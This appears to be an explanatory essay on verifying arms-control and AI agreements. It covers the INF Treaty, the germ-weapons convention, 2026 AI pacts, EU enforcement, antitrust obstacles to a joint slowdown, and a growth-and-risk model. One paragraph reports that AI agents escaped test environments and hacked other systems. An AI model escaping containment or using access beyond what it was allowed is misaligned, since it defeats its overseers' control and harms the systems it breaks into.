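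Monitoring can reveal more than a treaty requires. Software that searches satellite photographs for forbidden missile sites can also find targets to bomb, as the Maven system does. A state may therefore reject inspections even if it has no plans to cheat. Measuring something narrow helps, as with seismometers, which detect explosions but don't show what a country's factories make.

Rivals can also warn each other, as long as the warning reaches the right people. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. They had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear attack. AI could translate such a notice and forward it to every radar station in seconds. But an enemy could send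 a false notice to hide a real attack, so operators would still need to check it.

### Missiles and germs

The history of arms control shows how much agreements depend on inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these missiles could reach their targets in about ten minutes, so giving them up gave both sides more time to think. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

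Inspectors visited bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and were stationed permanently outside one factory in each country. The total ban made their work easier because any missile they found would prove a violation. Under a limit of 500, they would also have had to know how many others there were.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Countries later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected a draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets.

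Both treaties served an interest their members shared, at least on paper. The largest difference was that a missile is hard to hide, while a vaccine laboratory can look much like one that makes weapons. The number of countries also mattered, because two governments could work out detailed inspections for the INF Treaty, but the talks on germ weapons involved dozens. Even so, the INF Treaty suffered from having too few members. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and also because China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles it banned.

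Training the most capable AI resembles building missiles in some ways. It requires huge data centres, which satellites can see, and chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing, but they would know where to look. Using AI in older contests is more like germ research, because an army, a trading firm or a hacker can run a model on ordinary computers, and the same model may have lawful uses. Governments may therefore find it easier to limit the race to build AI than the contests that AI speeds up.

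Some promises can hold without inspectors because nobody gains much by breaking them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments cannot check each other's command systems, but neither has an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine. The promise could become harder to keep if faster weapons left leaders only a few minutes to decide.

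### The agreements and laws of 2026

The new international agreements on AI have so far required little. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web listed the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that didn't sign.

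The alerts could still be useful, since a company can warn others of a danger without waiting for every rival to join. The promise to test does less to address the race, because the companies can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a much broader global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year would be very fast for a treaty. Negotiators took more than two years to finish the text of the nuclear test ban, and it still hasn't entered into force three decades later. A framework that covered every use of AI would also have more members than the INF Treaty and be harder to verify.

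Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. If skipping a safeguard brought in an extra €2 billion, the company might decide to pay the fine, but losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

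The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would leave the companies' newest models uncovered. Even if the Commission wins that argument, its investigations will begin months after the break-ins.

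Voluntary company policies can't stop a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals, but a law that makes them all take the same precaution can. Other rules reduce what competitors gain from speed, as batch auctions would on stock exchanges, or limit how often they can act, as arXiv does with its cap on submissions. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Liability would give them a reason to fix flaws before selling the software, when one repair protects every customer.

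### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Companies could also agree to be careful, but antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price goes up and their customers lose. Four AI companies that agree to delay their next models would also be withholding a product, but the benefits of their caution would go largely to the public, including people who aren't their customers.

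Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

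The subscribers may find this hard to prove, because American courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and rivals can hold the same opinion without making one. But if the companies did agree to slow down, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, which is much the same argument people now make about AI. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

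Regulators can reduce this legal risk without letting companies fix their release dates together. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said companies could generally share information about cyber threats legally, as long as they didn't use it to coordinate prices or output. Similar guidance could cover warnings about dangerous AI behaviour. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would help companies share warnings and testing methods, but a joint pause would probably need a law, or at least an order from a regulator.

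### Could faster growth make the world safer?

These remedies all take time, which seems to favour slowing down. But Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024) that faster technological progress can often reduce the total risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

The first part of their argument is about how long the danger lasts. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level, and g(A) the speed at which technology moves through it. The total risk that builds up along the way is

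H = ∫ δ(A)/g(A) dA,

and the chance of survival is e^(−H). Doubling the speed at every level halves H, because people spend half as long at each dangerous level. For example, 100 years at a risk of 0.2% a year add up to an 18% chance of catastrophe. If people get through the same period in 50 years, the chance is about 10%.

The second part is that as people grow richer, they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety, because another purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that under a good policy, the yearly risk of catastrophe first rises with technology and then falls, so faster growth brings the safer period closer.

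The result can fail if haste itself creates danger. Some risks come from having a technology, such as a stock of nuclear weapons, and these shrink if people reach a safer period sooner. Others come from developing it, such as an experiment that might go wrong. Doing ten such experiments in five years instead of ten years leaves just as many chances for an accident, and if researchers skip precautions to save time, the total risk goes up. In the example of the dangerous century, halving the time while tripling the yearly risk would raise the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 26%.

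Safety also depends on whether anyone pays for it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's best results assume a policy that weighs the whole future against present consumption, and they accept that a bad enough policy failure can reverse their conclusion. Countries caught in a multipolar trap may spend far too little on safety even when they are rich. And if each new technology brings a new danger as large as the last one, there may never be a safer period.

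Finally, the remedies have to arrive sooner when technology does. Imagine a technology that advances one step a year. It carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe at the first step, 0.2% at the second and so on, until a remedy ends the danger after ten years. If progress doubles in speed, the result depends on where the remedy comes from:

| What the remedy requires | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
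|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of technical progress | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Ten years of negotiation | 5.4% | 10% |

Machine-checked proofs belong mostly in the first row, since they became practical when AI got better at writing them. Treaties and court cases are closer to the second row. Installing software updates falls between the two, because AI can help test an update, but a hospital still has to find an hour when it can switch off the machine being updated.
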